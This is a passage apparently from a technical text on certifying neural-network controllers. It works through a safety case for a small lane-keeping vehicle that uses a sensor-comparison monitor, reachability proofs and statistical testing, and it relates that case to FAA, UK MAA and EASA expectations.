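Outside aviation, the process industry's IEC 61511 still leaves out neural networks for safety functions. For autonomous road vehicles, UL 4600 has been in force since 2020. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a product to its evidence.

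### A worked safety argument

Suppose a small vehicle behaves like the one-number example, where x is its offset from the centre of its lane and |x| must stay at or below 1. With the original controller, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) − e(t), where e is the sensor error. Gusts and model errors can together shift x by up to another 0.1 per step. The vehicle has two position sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 when it works properly, and the network uses one of them. Every run starts with |x| at most 0.5.

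| Claim | Evidence | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors and the plant model stay within their error limits of 0.1 | statistical test | service conditions match the test |
| The network never acts on a reading that is wrong by more than 0.3 | run-time monitor that compares the sensors | at most one sensor is faulty |
| With errors up to 0.3, the offset never exceeds 0.5 | proof under a noise bound | the plant model, with its allowance of 0.1 |
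| If the monitor stops the vehicle, the offset stays below 1 | reachability proof over two steps | the brakes work within two steps |

The monitor stops the vehicle when the two readings differ by more than 0.2. A faulty sensor can be wrong by 0.3 without triggering the monitor, because the other sensor may be wrong by 0.1 in the same direction. The proof therefore has to cover an error of 0.3, three times the sensor's rated error. From any offset up to 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the vehicle never leaves that range while the network is steering.

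Once the monitor cuts off the steering, the offset can grow to 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7 after one step, 0.94 after two, and 1.23 after three, so the vehicle has to stop within two steps.

The statistical test is the weakest part of the argument. Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a billion breaks a limit would take 6.9 billion runs, by the earlier calculation for safe runs. The proofs cannot reduce this number, because they assume the limits that the test is meant to support. But they do let engineers avoid retesting the whole vehicle each time they retrain the network. Engineers can instead rerun the proof and reuse the sensor data, as long as the vehicle still drives in the conditions they recorded.

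The same pieces of evidence answer most of what the FAA has told manufacturers to expect. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants requirements for six characteristics of a trained model:

- **Precision**, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones, and **expected error** and **level of confidence** call mainly for statistics.
- **Sensitivity** to small input changes is an open-loop property that a network verifier can bound.
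- **Behaviour** inside the intended operating conditions is the subject of the closed-loop proof, while the monitor deals with some situations outside them.
- **Data completeness** means that the training and test data cover all valid inputs. No proof about the finished network can show this.

The monitor may also make the network less critical. The UK's Military Aviation Authority notes in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that safety monitors built with traditional techniques can do this for an AI component, so the network in the example might need a lower assurance level than the monitor and the brakes. It is less clear whether EASA would agree, since it gives no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system. In the example, it is not, because the backup can only stop the vehicle.

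Several claims still have no support from any of the four methods. Fog or the failure of a shared power supply could disable both sensors at once, and the monitor would not detect an error if both were wrong by the same amount. Engineers need records of how they built and installed the software to show that the vehicle runs the network they verified. Stopping in the lane keeps |x| below 1 but could cause a rear-end collision, which the specification does not cover.
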